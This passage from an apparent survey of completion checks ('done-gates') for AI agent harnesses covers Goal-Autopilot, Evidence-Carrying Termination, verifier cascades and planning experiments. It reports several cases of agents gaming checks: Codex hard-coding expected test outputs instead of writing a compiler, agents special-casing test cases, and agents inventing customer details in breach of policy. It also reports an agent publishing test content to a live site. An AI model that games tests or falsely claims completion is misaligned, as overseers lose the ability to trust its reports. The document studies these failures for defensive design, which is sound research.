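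If the goal is a counter that several threads can use at once, a good check runs 32 threads concurrently and compares the final count with the correct total. A weak check confirms only that the file `counter.py` exists. In both cases, completion depends only on the command's result, not on the agent's opinion of its work.

### The No-False-Success theorem

Goal-Autopilot's developer proves that the harness never records a false completion if three assumptions hold:

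1. There is no route around the checks. The harness records "done" only if every check in the plan has run and passed.
2. The checks are sound. If a check passes, the condition it tests is true.
3. The plan covers the goal. If every condition in the plan is true, the goal is met.

The proof is a chain of three steps, and each step uses one assumption, in the same order:

done ⇒ every check passed ⇒ every condition is true ⇒ the goal is met

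For the chain to work, each condition must also stay true after its check. If the agent writes a correct file in the first state and breaks it in the fourth, the early check will already have passed, so the harness would have to rerun that check at the end to catch the error.

A developer can test the first two assumptions because they concern ordinary code, as Goal-Autopilot did with unit tests. Coverage is harder to test because a model writes a new plan for every goal, and the plan's checks must together establish the goal even if some of them are weak. For example, a command that confirms that `counter.py` exists is sound, since the file does exist when the command passes, but it establishes very little. A plan made up of such checks doesn't cover the goal.

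The theorem guarantees only partial correctness, which means that if the program gives an answer, the answer is right. It does not guarantee that a run will ever reach "done", so even a harness that never accepts anything is partially correct. Total correctness also requires the program to finish.

### Plans that leave out requirements

The developer first tried the system on small programming tasks, without the auditor. Of 84 development runs, three ended in a real false completion. All three came from Goal-Autopilot with the weakest model, and all three had the same cause:

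| What the goal asked for | What the plan checked |
|---|---|
| `hello.py` with a passing test | A file called `hellopy.py` exists, is executable and runs |
| `safearith.py`, a calculator that handles arithmetic expressions and rejects malicious input, with tests | A file called `safearithpy.py` contains a function that adds two integers |
| `urldedup.py`, which removes duplicate web addresses even if they differ in capitals, trailing slashes or fragments | A file called `urldeduppy.py` removes exact duplicates |

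In each case, the agent did everything the plan required and passed every check. The checks were sound, and the harness gave the agent no way to bypass them. The only failure was that the checks did not cover every original requirement, because the goal compiler had shortened the list before the agent started work.

The plan made this model perform worse. It completed six of the seven tasks in a ReAct loop with no plan or checks, but only two with Goal-Autopilot. Any task decomposer carries this risk, and a done-gate makes it more serious because the gate tests the work against the faulty list and then certifies the work as complete.

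### The plan auditor

The developer added the auditor to catch such plans. Its first part is a script of about 60 lines with three rules:

- Every Python filename in the goal must also appear in the plan.
- If the goal mentions tests, the plan must mention them too.
- If the goal contains a word such as "reject", "attack" or "safe", the plan must contain one from a similar list.

The second part is a language model, separate from the one that wrote the plan. It reads the goal and the plan, without running anything, and looks for requirements the plan doesn't mention. An answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

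The script matches words, so a plan can satisfy it without testing anything useful. It searches the descriptions of the states as well as the commands, so a filename that appears only in a description still counts. The word "assert" anywhere in the plan satisfies the third rule, even if the assertion is unrelated to malicious input. The model can catch some of these gaps. For example, it flagged that one plan for the counter had the right filename but no check for use by several threads.

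With the auditor on, the weakest model stalled on all seven tasks, so it produced no false completions and no correct ones.

In a pilot of 35 runs with five models, the auditor blocked 14 plans, seven of which would have led to correct code by the developer's account. One task was to write a function that joins file paths and rejects parent-directory steps, absolute paths, symbolic links, drive letters and null bytes. Three of the four stronger models wrote plans that didn't list every item, and the auditor blocked them. These plans did lack the coverage that the guarantee requires, but a run can still succeed without it because an agent can do more than its plan demands.

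### Whether a harness can check coverage

An auditor that compares the plan with the goal can't find a requirement that isn't in the goal. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a system that writes checks for agent tasks, give the example of a refund. Company policy, not the request, requires the agent to get confirmation beforehand and report the result afterwards. A plan for Mei Davis's return could cover everything in her message and still omit the step of getting an explicit yes.

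In *Veritas*, the model that writes the checks can search a library of 19,603 domain rules. This library and two other additions raised agreement with *τ²-bench*'s official verdicts from 0.56 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the rules came from other tasks and policy documents in the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller for a company that has to collect its own rules.

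Work on formal specifications also suggests that coverage is the weak point. A specification states what a program must do, and a verifier can prove that the code satisfies it. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 automatically written specifications for Java methods, all accepted by a verifier. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the method's result, and only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in large Java projects.

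Coverage can be checked if the task is written in a fixed vocabulary. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) require every new subgoal to carry machine-checkable evidence that it stays within the approved task. Someone trusted still has to approve a version of the task in that vocabulary, and that version can omit something the user wanted.

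### Goal-Autopilot's 3,150-run test

The main evaluation compared Goal-Autopilot, with its auditor, against the retry method Reflexion and StateFlow. StateFlow also moves an agent through a series of states, but it can reach "done" without an executed check. Each system attempted 70 programming tasks five times with each of three models, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Twenty of the tasks were small functions with a trap for careless programmers, and 50 were real repository issues from SWE-bench Lite.

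| | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Correct completions | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False completions | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct work without a claim | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stalls | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| False completions as % of all runs | 0.95 | 8.10 | 25.05 |
| False completions as % of completion claims | 11 | 48 | 47 |

The published table lists 85 correct completions for Goal-Autopilot, which brings its row to 1,055 runs. The reported success rates, 26.67% on the small tasks and zero on SWE-bench Lite, imply 80 correct completions, which would bring the row to 1,050. Three runs counted as stalls ended with a plan marked "done" that the oracle rejected. Counting them as false completions would raise Goal-Autopilot's false-completion rate from 0.95% to 1.2%.

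The differences in false completion rates are far too large to be due to chance, and they come almost entirely from SWE-bench Lite. On those issues, StateFlow falsely claimed completion in 33.7% of runs, Reflexion in 10.3% and Goal-Autopilot in 0.7%. On the small tasks, the rates were 3.3%, 2.7% and 1.7%, in the same order, and the difference between StateFlow and Goal-Autopilot was not statistically significant.

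An earlier test also found no benefit on easy tasks. Two stronger models each attempted seven small tasks, once with Goal-Autopilot and once in a plain ReAct loop, and all 28 runs succeeded. The gate had no errors to catch, and the plain loop was simpler.

In the first version of the main test, both rival systems appeared to make false claims of success in 100% of runs. An invalid command option had stopped the model from running, but the rivals' scripts still exited normally, and the evaluation software counted a normal exit as a claim of success. This error was itself a false pass caused by a bad termination signal. The developer noticed it only because the result looked too extreme, then fixed it and repeated all 2,100 runs of the two rival systems.

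### What the comparison leaves open

The Goal-Autopilot paper presents StateFlow as an ablation of the executed checks because it has a similar structure but lacks them. But Goal-Autopilot also had the auditor, which caused 866 of the 928 stalls (93.3%) by rejecting the plan before the agent had acted. Another 43 runs reached the time limit. The checks may have rejected bad work in some of those runs, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many.

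At least 91% of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs ended with a blocked plan, before any work began. There were 866 blocked plans in total, and only 183 stalls occurred on the small tasks, so at least 683 of the blocked plans were for SWE-bench Lite. The data therefore can't support the developer's conclusion that these models could not solve the issues in ten minutes.

A fair test of the checks would need one version of Goal-Autopilot with the checks but no auditor, and another with the auditor but no checks. The small development runs included the version without the auditor, but not on SWE-bench Lite, where false completions were common.

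The developer also points out that all ten false completions came from the strongest of the three models. This answers the objection that the models were too weak to produce plausible wrong work. The strongest model's false completion rate was 2.9% with Goal-Autopilot, 22.3% with Reflexion and 64.6% with StateFlow. The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the auditor, since a blocked plan can't lead to a false claim with any model.

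### The always-refuse baseline

A harness that refused every task would never record "done", so it would have a false-completion rate of zero and satisfy the No-False-Success theorem. Any evaluation of a done-gate therefore needs to compare it with this baseline.

On SWE-bench Lite, Goal-Autopilot completed no tasks correctly and reported five completions, all of them false. A system that always refused to report completion would have done better, because it would have made no false claims. Goal-Autopilot outperformed StateFlow there because it claimed completion less often, though its claims were no more reliable.

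On the small tasks, Goal-Autopilot did much better than it would have by refusing to claim completion. It claimed completion 85 times, and 80 of those claims were correct. A user who can check or redo a stalled task might reasonably prefer Goal-Autopilot to a system that completes more tasks but makes more errors. The choice depends on how much harm a false completion does compared with a stall, and the developer argues that a stall does less harm when nobody will check the work before others use it.

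One way to stop a gate from scoring well just by refusing to claim completion is to report two numbers, the share of cases the system answers and the error rate on those answers. *SelectiveNet* (2019) uses both for image classifiers and other predictors that may decline to answer. The first is called "coverage", which is unrelated to plan coverage. Goal-Autopilot claimed completion in 9% of runs, and 11% of its claims were false. StateFlow claimed completion in 53% of runs, and 47% of its claims were false. A curve showing how the error rate changes with the share of runs claimed complete would allow a direct comparison, but only one point is available for each system.

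*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores a check by adding the percentage of correct solutions it accepts to the percentage of incorrect solutions it rejects, then subtracting 100. A perfect check scores 100, and a check that always accepts or always rejects scores 0.

Checks that reject every solution are common. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checks for 222 agent tasks. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. In the records they analysed in detail, 88–96% of the wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. GPT-6 Astra had the best score with a common harness, at 62.1.

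One check that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a bank's customer-service task listed the tools an agent was allowed to use. The list left out a permitted read-only query, so the check rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tried to test the check on a correct solution first, but it had used up its budget for running code. Running every new check on at least one solution known to be correct would expose this fault.

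The score is valid only if every gate checks the same finished work. If it were calculated from the runs in the table above, Goal-Autopilot would get 70 and StateFlow 63, because each plan the auditor blocked would count as a correct rejection. Because the auditor stops the agent from working, the gate has almost no correct work to reject.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents rather than gates. It pairs each task an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one it should refuse or ask about, and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

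### How Evidence-Carrying Termination works

ECT checks the agent's final answer rather than its plan. It suits tasks in which the agent looks up data and reports values, and it uses four parts:

- The contract lists every value the answer must contain, which entities and dates it must refer to, how many pieces of evidence it needs and which calculations are allowed. Someone trusted writes it before the run, and the agent can't change it.
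- The ledger is the record of tool results. Each entry, or receipt, gives the value, where it came from, what it refers to and whether the call succeeded.
- The certificate is the agent's request to stop. For each required value, it states the value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that connects them.
- Replay is the final test. A program repeats the calculation from the receipts and compares the result with the agent's value.

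The contract can allow only operations from a fixed list, such as adding, subtracting, sorting or finding the largest value. The agent can't submit its own code as a calculation. Replay therefore gives the same result every time and never calls a language model.

### One claim through the verifier

Suppose a user asks how much a shop's sales in Lyon rose from March to April. The agent looks up both months and gets receipt A, with sales of 1,200 in March, and receipt B, with sales of 1,500 in April. Its certificate states that the increase is 300, cites both receipts and names subtraction as the calculation. The verifier goes through these checks in order:

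| Check | In this example | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger | The codes for both match | A certificate from an earlier run |
| Every required value is present, with no forbidden extras | "Increase" is there | An answer with no figure for the increase |
| Each receipt exists, succeeded and was validated | A and B are in the ledger | A receipt the agent invented |
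| The receipts have the right number, place and dates | Two receipts, Lyon, March and April | April sales from Paris |
| The contract allows this exact calculation | April minus March | March minus April |
| Replay gives the stated value | 1,500 − 1,200 = 300 | An agent that wrote 330 |

The codes in the first row are digests, short strings computed from the contents of a record. If anyone changes the record, the digest changes too.

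If every check passes, the harness lets the agent stop. If one fails, the verifier returns "continue" with a reason, and the agent can make another call or correct its answer. An internal error in the verifier also leads to "continue". Giving up needs a separate rule, because a failed certificate doesn't show that the task is impossible.

ECT guarantees that every value in an accepted answer follows from the tool results if the contract states everything the task requires and the ledger records those results faithfully. It doesn't establish that the results are true. If the shop's database has the wrong sales for April, the certificate passes even though the answer is wrong.

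### What the tests of ECT showed

Liu first tested the verifier on fixed snapshots of 36 invented tasks. Each task had one correct version and eight with a deliberate fault, such as a missing value or evidence about the wrong entity. ECT accepted all 36 correct versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. The main comparison, a completion check taken from an existing agent, accepted 252 of the faulty versions.

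This gap is weak evidence about ordinary use. The comparison check used shortcuts that never called a language model, and it accepted seven of the eight faults on every task. Two even simpler stopping rules and a self-check accepted the same number. Liu also chose most of the faults to match the checks in ECT, so a verifier with those checks should catch them. A stronger baseline, a language model that read the whole record, accepted 56 faulty versions but also blocked the agent from stopping on 18 of the 36 correct ones.

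Ablations show which checks the result depended on. Each one removed a check and counted the new errors on the 36 snapshots with the matching fault:

| Check removed | Matching fault | New errors out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| All required values present | One value missing | 36 accepted |
| Replay | A value changed after the lookup | 36 accepted |
| Right task, place and dates | Evidence with the wrong scope | 12 accepted |
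| Successful and validated call | A hidden tool error | 0 |
| Receipt exists in the ledger | An invented receipt | 0 |
| Recovery still available | A repeated call with another option open | 36 declared stuck |

A check with a zero may still be useful, because another check may have caught the same fault. For example, an invented receipt also leaves the answer without the evidence it needs. No fault in the set tested the rule about allowed calculations.

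A second test let agents keep working after the verifier's decision. Each run began either with enough evidence to answer or with some evidence missing that the agent could still find. The main comparison was with the full controller built around the earlier completion check. That controller can try once to recover when an agent is stuck.

| | ECT | Controller | Model reading the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
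| Stopped too early, from 66 incomplete starts | 0 | 40 | 18 |
| Finished with full support, from all 132 starts | 97 | 92 | 64 |
| Failed to stop, from 66 complete starts | 0 | 0 | 21 |

ECT greatly reduced early stops, with a 95% interval of 41 to 79 percentage points. The difference in finished tasks was 3.8 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 9.1, so ECT probably didn't reduce completion. Liu had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most ten points. Counting finished tasks guards against the always-refuse problem, because a rule that never let the agent stop would have finished none of the 132.

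Most of the early stops that ECT prevented became unfinished runs. ECT and the controller both stopped correctly from all 66 complete starts. From incomplete starts, ECT reached 31 supported completions and the controller reached 26, so ECT finished about five more tasks. ECT's other 35 incomplete starts ended without an accepted answer. Each run allowed only four decisions and three extra tool calls, and a larger allowance might have let more runs finish.

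ECT used an average of 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller. The extra cost was about a quarter of a US cent. These tasks were short, and a long task that needed hundreds of receipts could cost much more.

The second test used new tasks and included three new types of fault. In the 18 runs with those faults, ECT never stopped too early, while the controller did in six. But these faults also concerned the contract, the tasks were again synthetic, and the main results came from only 22 separate tasks. The test doesn't show how ECT would handle a kind of error its designer hadn't considered.

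### What each design has to trust

The done-gate and LongHorizon-Harness both take the final decision away from the agent that did the work, but each still depends on something it can't verify. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), built for long computer tasks, differs from the done-gate in relying on models throughout. One model inspects the environment but can't change it, and a manager model reads its reports and decides whether the task is finished.

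| | Goal-Autopilot | ECT | *LongHorizon-Harness* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What permits "done" | Every command in the plan has passed | Every required value replays from the ledger | The manager judges that the inspected state meets the goal |
| Source of the requirements | A model's plan, which an auditor reads | A contract written before the run | The manager's reading of the task |
| What else has to be reliable | The commands and the harness | The program that records tool results, and the sources of the data | The inspecting model |
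| Main limit | The plan may omit requirements | Someone has to write a contract for each type of task | Either model may misjudge the work |

In ECT, a person writes the requirements instead of a model. This avoids the faulty plans that caused Goal-Autopilot's early false completions, but the person can also forget a requirement. Writing a contract by hand makes most sense for a report that a company needs every week, because one contract can serve many runs. A programming agent that gets a different issue each time would need a new contract for each one, and a model would probably have to write it.

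## How do done-gates fail, and what do they cost?

A done-gate can accept work that passes its check but misses the goal, and it can reject or delay work that was already correct. If a language model judges the work, it may make the same mistake as the agent that did it.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, which it could run repeatedly while it worked. The researchers then ran held-out tests that the agent never saw. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in a single query. The visible pass rate minus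 the held-out pass rate measures how much the visible tests overstate how well the agent's program works.

In the most extreme case, the coding agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line program that stored the expected output for each visible test. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

The harness generated several versions and kept the one with the highest score on the visible tests, which used stored answers. It dropped an earlier version, a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A done-gate that required 95% of the visible tests to pass would also have rejected the compiler and accepted the stored answers.

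Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises its score without meeting the real goal. That term is too broad, because combining features is harder than building them separately, and an agent can fail at it without trying to game the tests. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed.

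A gap between visible and held-out test scores can also appear without gaming. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the extra failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the standard suite doesn't test for this. The same fault, a lack of plan coverage, caused Goal-Autopilot's early false completions.

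Agents that design their own checks make similar mistakes. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get software from research papers running, and they ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves. For three of the five models, the agent had run a real test of the software in all 32 of these failures, but the test was too weak, aimed at the wrong target or missed a requirement.

### Hidden tests and read-only tests

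A developer can hide the tests from the agent or stop the agent from editing them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) compared these approaches using tests that contradict the written task, so that an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered success on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only tests restored the ordinary success rate and prevented edits, but agents could still write code that handled the test cases as special cases.

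Hidden tests are also a finite sample, so passing them doesn't prove that the work meets every requirement. If a done-gate reports each failure to the agent and lets it try again, the agent can gradually fit its work to the hidden tests. To measure how well such a gate works, an evaluator needs another set of tests that the gate never uses.

### Judges that share the worker's errors

Many goals have no ready-made test, so developers ask a model to judge the work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on maths, puzzles and knowledge questions. It measured a judge's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of questions right, and 75% of the answers its judge accepts are right, the benefit is 15 percentage points.

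The benefit was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had written it. Apart from shared errors, self-judging may have helped little because Qwen3 models already rechecked their work in 96% of their answers, which left less for a second check to find.

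*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that judges accepted their own wrong answers to questions about medical images more readily than other models' wrong answers. The study used only wrong answers and hid which model had written each one. To separate shared errors from general leniency, it compared acceptance rates after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

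Zhang and colleagues ran the closest comparison for agents, testing seven coding models. When a completion gate sent the agent back to check its own work, average success changed by −0.5 to +6.2 percentage points, depending on the gate and the benchmark. Gates that rejected the agent's first claim of completion raised costs by about 50–75%. A separate critic improved success by 3.9 to 9.5 points and raised costs by at most 25%, partly because the critic was a cheap model.

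The critic started with a fresh context and could run its own tests on the agent's files. In one task, an agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and the new program passed the agent's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the original format had none. The agent fixed the error and passed.

The critic's advantage may come more from new tests than from being a different model. Every agent had the same critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, and the two agents that gained the most from it on Terminal-Bench were also Qwen models.

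A judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent ignored. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs already contained something that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs, so these shares are approximate. A judge that relies on the same source as the agent can miss the error too, for example if both read the same outdated copy of Mei Davis's order.

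### Executed checks against model judges

Code that inspects the result directly can avoid some of these errors. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A handwritten check of the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language model that read the record of the run matched it on 95.

Executed checks lose much of this advantage when a model writes them without first inspecting the application, because they may test for the result in the wrong place. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared a model judge, automatically generated checks and its own system, which inspects the application before writing a check. The table gives error rates on phone tasks (AndroidWorld) and desktop tasks (OSWorld).

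| | Wrong work accepted, phone (%) | Correct work rejected, phone (%) | Wrong work accepted, desktop (%) | Correct work rejected, desktop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 15.4 | 30.3 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| Generated checks | 16.9 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 21.9 |
| VeriCUA | 7.7 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 28.7 |

VeriCUA accepted about half as much wrong work as the other two. It gave no verdict on 18% of phone tasks and 22% of desktop tasks, and those cases appear in the table as rejections. As a result, it rejected more correct work on desktop tasks than either of the others.

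### Why extra judges add less than expected

A developer might require several judges to accept the work. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this achieves when the judges share blind spots. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start, and let α be the chance that a judge accepts a particular wrong answer. If right answers always pass, the share of right answers among those that pass *k* judges is:

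p / (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

The average is over all wrong answers. If they are all equally easy to catch, it shrinks quickly as *k* grows. But if some wrong answers get past nearly every judge, those are the ones left after the first few, and later judges catch few of them. The table assumes that half the answers start out right and that each judge catches 70% of wrong ones. The last column also assumes a correlation of 0.3 between any two judges' verdicts on a wrong answer.

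| Judges | Accepted answers that are right, independent errors (%) | Accepted answers that are right, shared errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 97.4 | 91.3 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 95.3 |
| 10 | 99.999 | 98.2 |

If 10% of the wrong answers fool every judge, no number of judges can raise the share of right answers above 90.9%.

These figures come from a model, but measurements of real judges also show shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine gave about as much as two independent judges.

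Each extra judge can also reject right answers. If five judges each reject 10% of them independently, only 59% pass all five. Han shows that extra judges can also make the accepted answers less reliable. This happens when some wrong answers pass almost every time but few right ones do.

### What correct work pays

Model-written checks reject correct work most often when they have to inspect a changed environment. In tests by Yin and colleagues, generated checks accepted an average of 79.2% of correct solutions when they only examined tool calls. They accepted 40.2% of correct code changes and 27.7% of correct solutions on tasks that changed an account or database. One check for cancelling a booking rejected all seven correct solutions because it required a particular format in the raw text of each call. The model had tested its check only on calls already converted to another form.

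In earlier examples, Goal-Autopilot's auditor blocked plans that would have led to correct code, and Evidence-Carrying Termination used more turns and tokens. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final verifier rejected 83 of 137 incorrect retail runs but also 16 of 92 correct ones.

Reopening finished work can also damage it. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that, when asked to recheck its work, published test content to a live site. It left the content there and failed the task.

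### Meiklejohn's permit gate

Christopher Meiklejohn built a gate to slow down the AI agents that worked on Zabriskie, his app for live music fans. Every change needed a permit, a file stating which parts of the code could change, how risky the change was and which tests showed that it worked. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* that every page of the app went blank during a concert on 14 April.

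The agents had met all the gate's formal requirements, and the tests had passed. But the tests had checked the page while it was still loading, and it crashed only when loading finished. Meiklejohn needed to undo the change immediately. The normal route would have taken about ten minutes, because the fix also had to pass the permit gate and the other automatic checks, so he bypassed them and restored earlier versions directly on the hosting service.

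A week later, Meiklejohn counted what the gate had caught and then removed it (*The Tax on the Happy Path*, 2026). The gate had failed four times in the last 100 runs of the automatic checks, and each time the ordinary tests had failed too, for the same reason. Its own rules about scope and risk had blocked nothing. Each time a developer or agent brought new work from the main code into a pending change, the change's proof expired and all the tests had to run again. In a busy week, this could happen five or six times for a single change.

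Meiklejohn proposes two tests of a gate's worth:

- Does it catch failures that the other checks would miss?
- Does passing it cost less, over the life of the project, than the failures it prevents?

His count covers about a week on one project, and it can't show whether the gate deterred agents from going outside the declared scope. Still, a developer can answer much of the first question from ordinary logs by looking at what else failed whenever the gate did.

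### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues measured the drawbacks of checking each action in 2,970 customer-service runs. One of their designs added a planning step and a verifier that knew the company's policy. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it, with a limit of three attempts. The table compares this design with a plain agent. "Safe" means the agent completed the task without breaking the policy.

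| Model and domain | Completed, plain (%) | Completed, verifier (%) | Completed safely, plain (%) | Completed safely, verifier (%) | Tokens used, relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0× |

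The verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed, so the "tax" here is mostly extra computation, some of it used for planning. The safety gain was disappointingly small. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet almost all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks still broke the policy.

They attribute the gap to the agents, which seldom found a permitted way to continue after a rejection. The harness let an action through after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 runs across the whole experiment, so the limit made almost no difference. An agent's failure to recover can explain why a run fails, but not why GPT-OSS-20B had about 72 unsafe completions in retail with this design alone. A likely cause is that the verifier missed the most common violation, in which the agent invented a customer's details instead of asking for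 them. The same small model served as both agent and verifier, and it had to judge from text whether a detail was real. A program could instead compare each detail with the earlier messages and tool results.

### Hard gates against written rules

The simplest alternative to a gate is a written instruction, but agents follow instructions unevenly. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria et al. (2026) checked 2,053 instructions that developers had written for coding agents. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every change examined and 37.3% in none. Wording also matters. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions and 64.2% of conditional ones.

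In *A cheap model with a hard gate beats a frontier model*, Warren tested his own product by comparing a gate with written rules. Claude models built a small calculator language over several rounds, with a limit on how complex any function could be. In some runs the model was only told the limit, in some it was also told to review its own code, and in others a gate sent the code back until it complied.

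In the first test, Claude Opus never broke the stated rule in ten rounds, and Warren concluded that the gate was worthless. When he repeated the test, the same prompt led to violations in four rounds out of ten. He then ran 30 rounds for each combination:

| | Sonnet: rounds with a violation | Sonnet: cost per round | Opus: rounds with a violation | Opus: cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated | 47% | $0.15 | 27% | $0.28 |
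| Rule stated, with self-review | 47% | $0.18 | 10% | $0.31 |
| Gate | 3% | $0.20 | 0% | $0.46 |

The gate's violation rates are low almost by design, since it blocks the same violations that the experiment counts. The more informative results are that a clear instruction was unreliable even with the stronger model, and that Sonnet with the gate cost less than Opus without it. The experiment covers only one small task, and a function can stay within a complexity limit and still be badly written.

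The gate also did harm when the model was too weak. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three, violated the rule in 93% of rounds without the gate and 3% with it. But with the gate, it sometimes broke the calculator while simplifying the code, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell to 90%. The repeated repairs also made Haiku more expensive than Sonnet when both used the gate.

Based on Warren's figures, the gate in Meiklejohn's second test cost roughly $0.11 for each violation it prevented with Sonnet and $0.67 with Opus, compared with stating the rule. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much trouble an overcomplicated function causes later, which the experiment did not measure.

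## Do planning and completion checks improve outcomes?

Plans and completion checks can both improve outcomes. A good plan can raise the share of tasks an agent gets right. A final check alone can't, because the agent has already stopped working, but it can keep the harness from accepting wrong results.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, September 2026) offers the most direct comparison of planning and completion checks, testing each separately on the customer-service tasks of *τ²-bench*. Prewritten plans raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points. A final verifier cut false passes from 57.2% of runs to 21.0%, but it also withheld 17% of the correct results.

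### How the study separates the effects

The researchers compared several versions of the same agent, called arms. The main ones were:

| Arm | What the harness adds |
|---|---|
| No support | Nothing beyond the instructions, the tools and the standard loop |
| Real plan | A plan that a person wrote in advance for this task |
| Sham plan | Shuffled words from the company's policy, as many as in the real plan |
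| Self-written plan | A plan that the agent's own model writes before it starts |
| Final verifier | A model call that accepts or rejects the result after the run |
| Full stack | The real plan, the final verifier, memory, rules for tool calls and a checker that can ask for repairs during the run |

The sham plan works like a placebo. Adding a plan gives the agent guidance but also lengthens the prompt, which could change the agent's behaviour regardless of the plan's content. The sham plan has the same length and label as the real one, so any difference in their effects should come from the content.

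In one task, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. The real plan has 95 words and lists the agent's steps: find the account and the order, look for a larger bottle and a brighter lamp, present both exchanges with their prices, and wait for an explicit yes. The sham plan also has 95 words, but it contains stretches such as "otherwise an - e.g. user to to changed". A readable but unhelpful plan would have been a stricter control, because this one is obviously not advice.

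The planning experiment had 1,227 runs on 24 retail tasks with five models. A second experiment compared the components in 1,547 runs on 16 retail tasks with six models, and a pilot added 233 runs on six airline tasks. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo.

### What a real plan added

The main analysis paired runs of the same model on the same task, one with a real plan and one with a sham plan. Across 265 pairs, agents with real plans succeeded 19 more times, a gain of 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). The pairs came from four models and the 23 tasks that required a change to the database. The researchers excluded the fifth model, MiniMax, because it never succeeded without a plan.

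| Model | No plan: success (%) | Sham plan (%) | Real plan (%) | Self-written plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.3 | 57.4 | 70.6 | 60.3 |
| Doubao Pro | 52.2 | 59.4 | 63.8 | 59.4 |
| Kimi 32k | 11.6 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen Turbo | 10.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.7 |
| All four | 34.3 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 39.3 |

Overall, agents did about as well with a sham plan as with no plan, so the real plans didn't look better than the shams just because the shuffled text confused the agents. Doubao Pro, however, did better with a sham plan than with no plan. Its success rate was 11.6 points higher with a real plan than with no plan, but only 4.4 points higher than with a sham. Comparing real plans only with no plan would therefore have overstated how much the plan's content helped this model.

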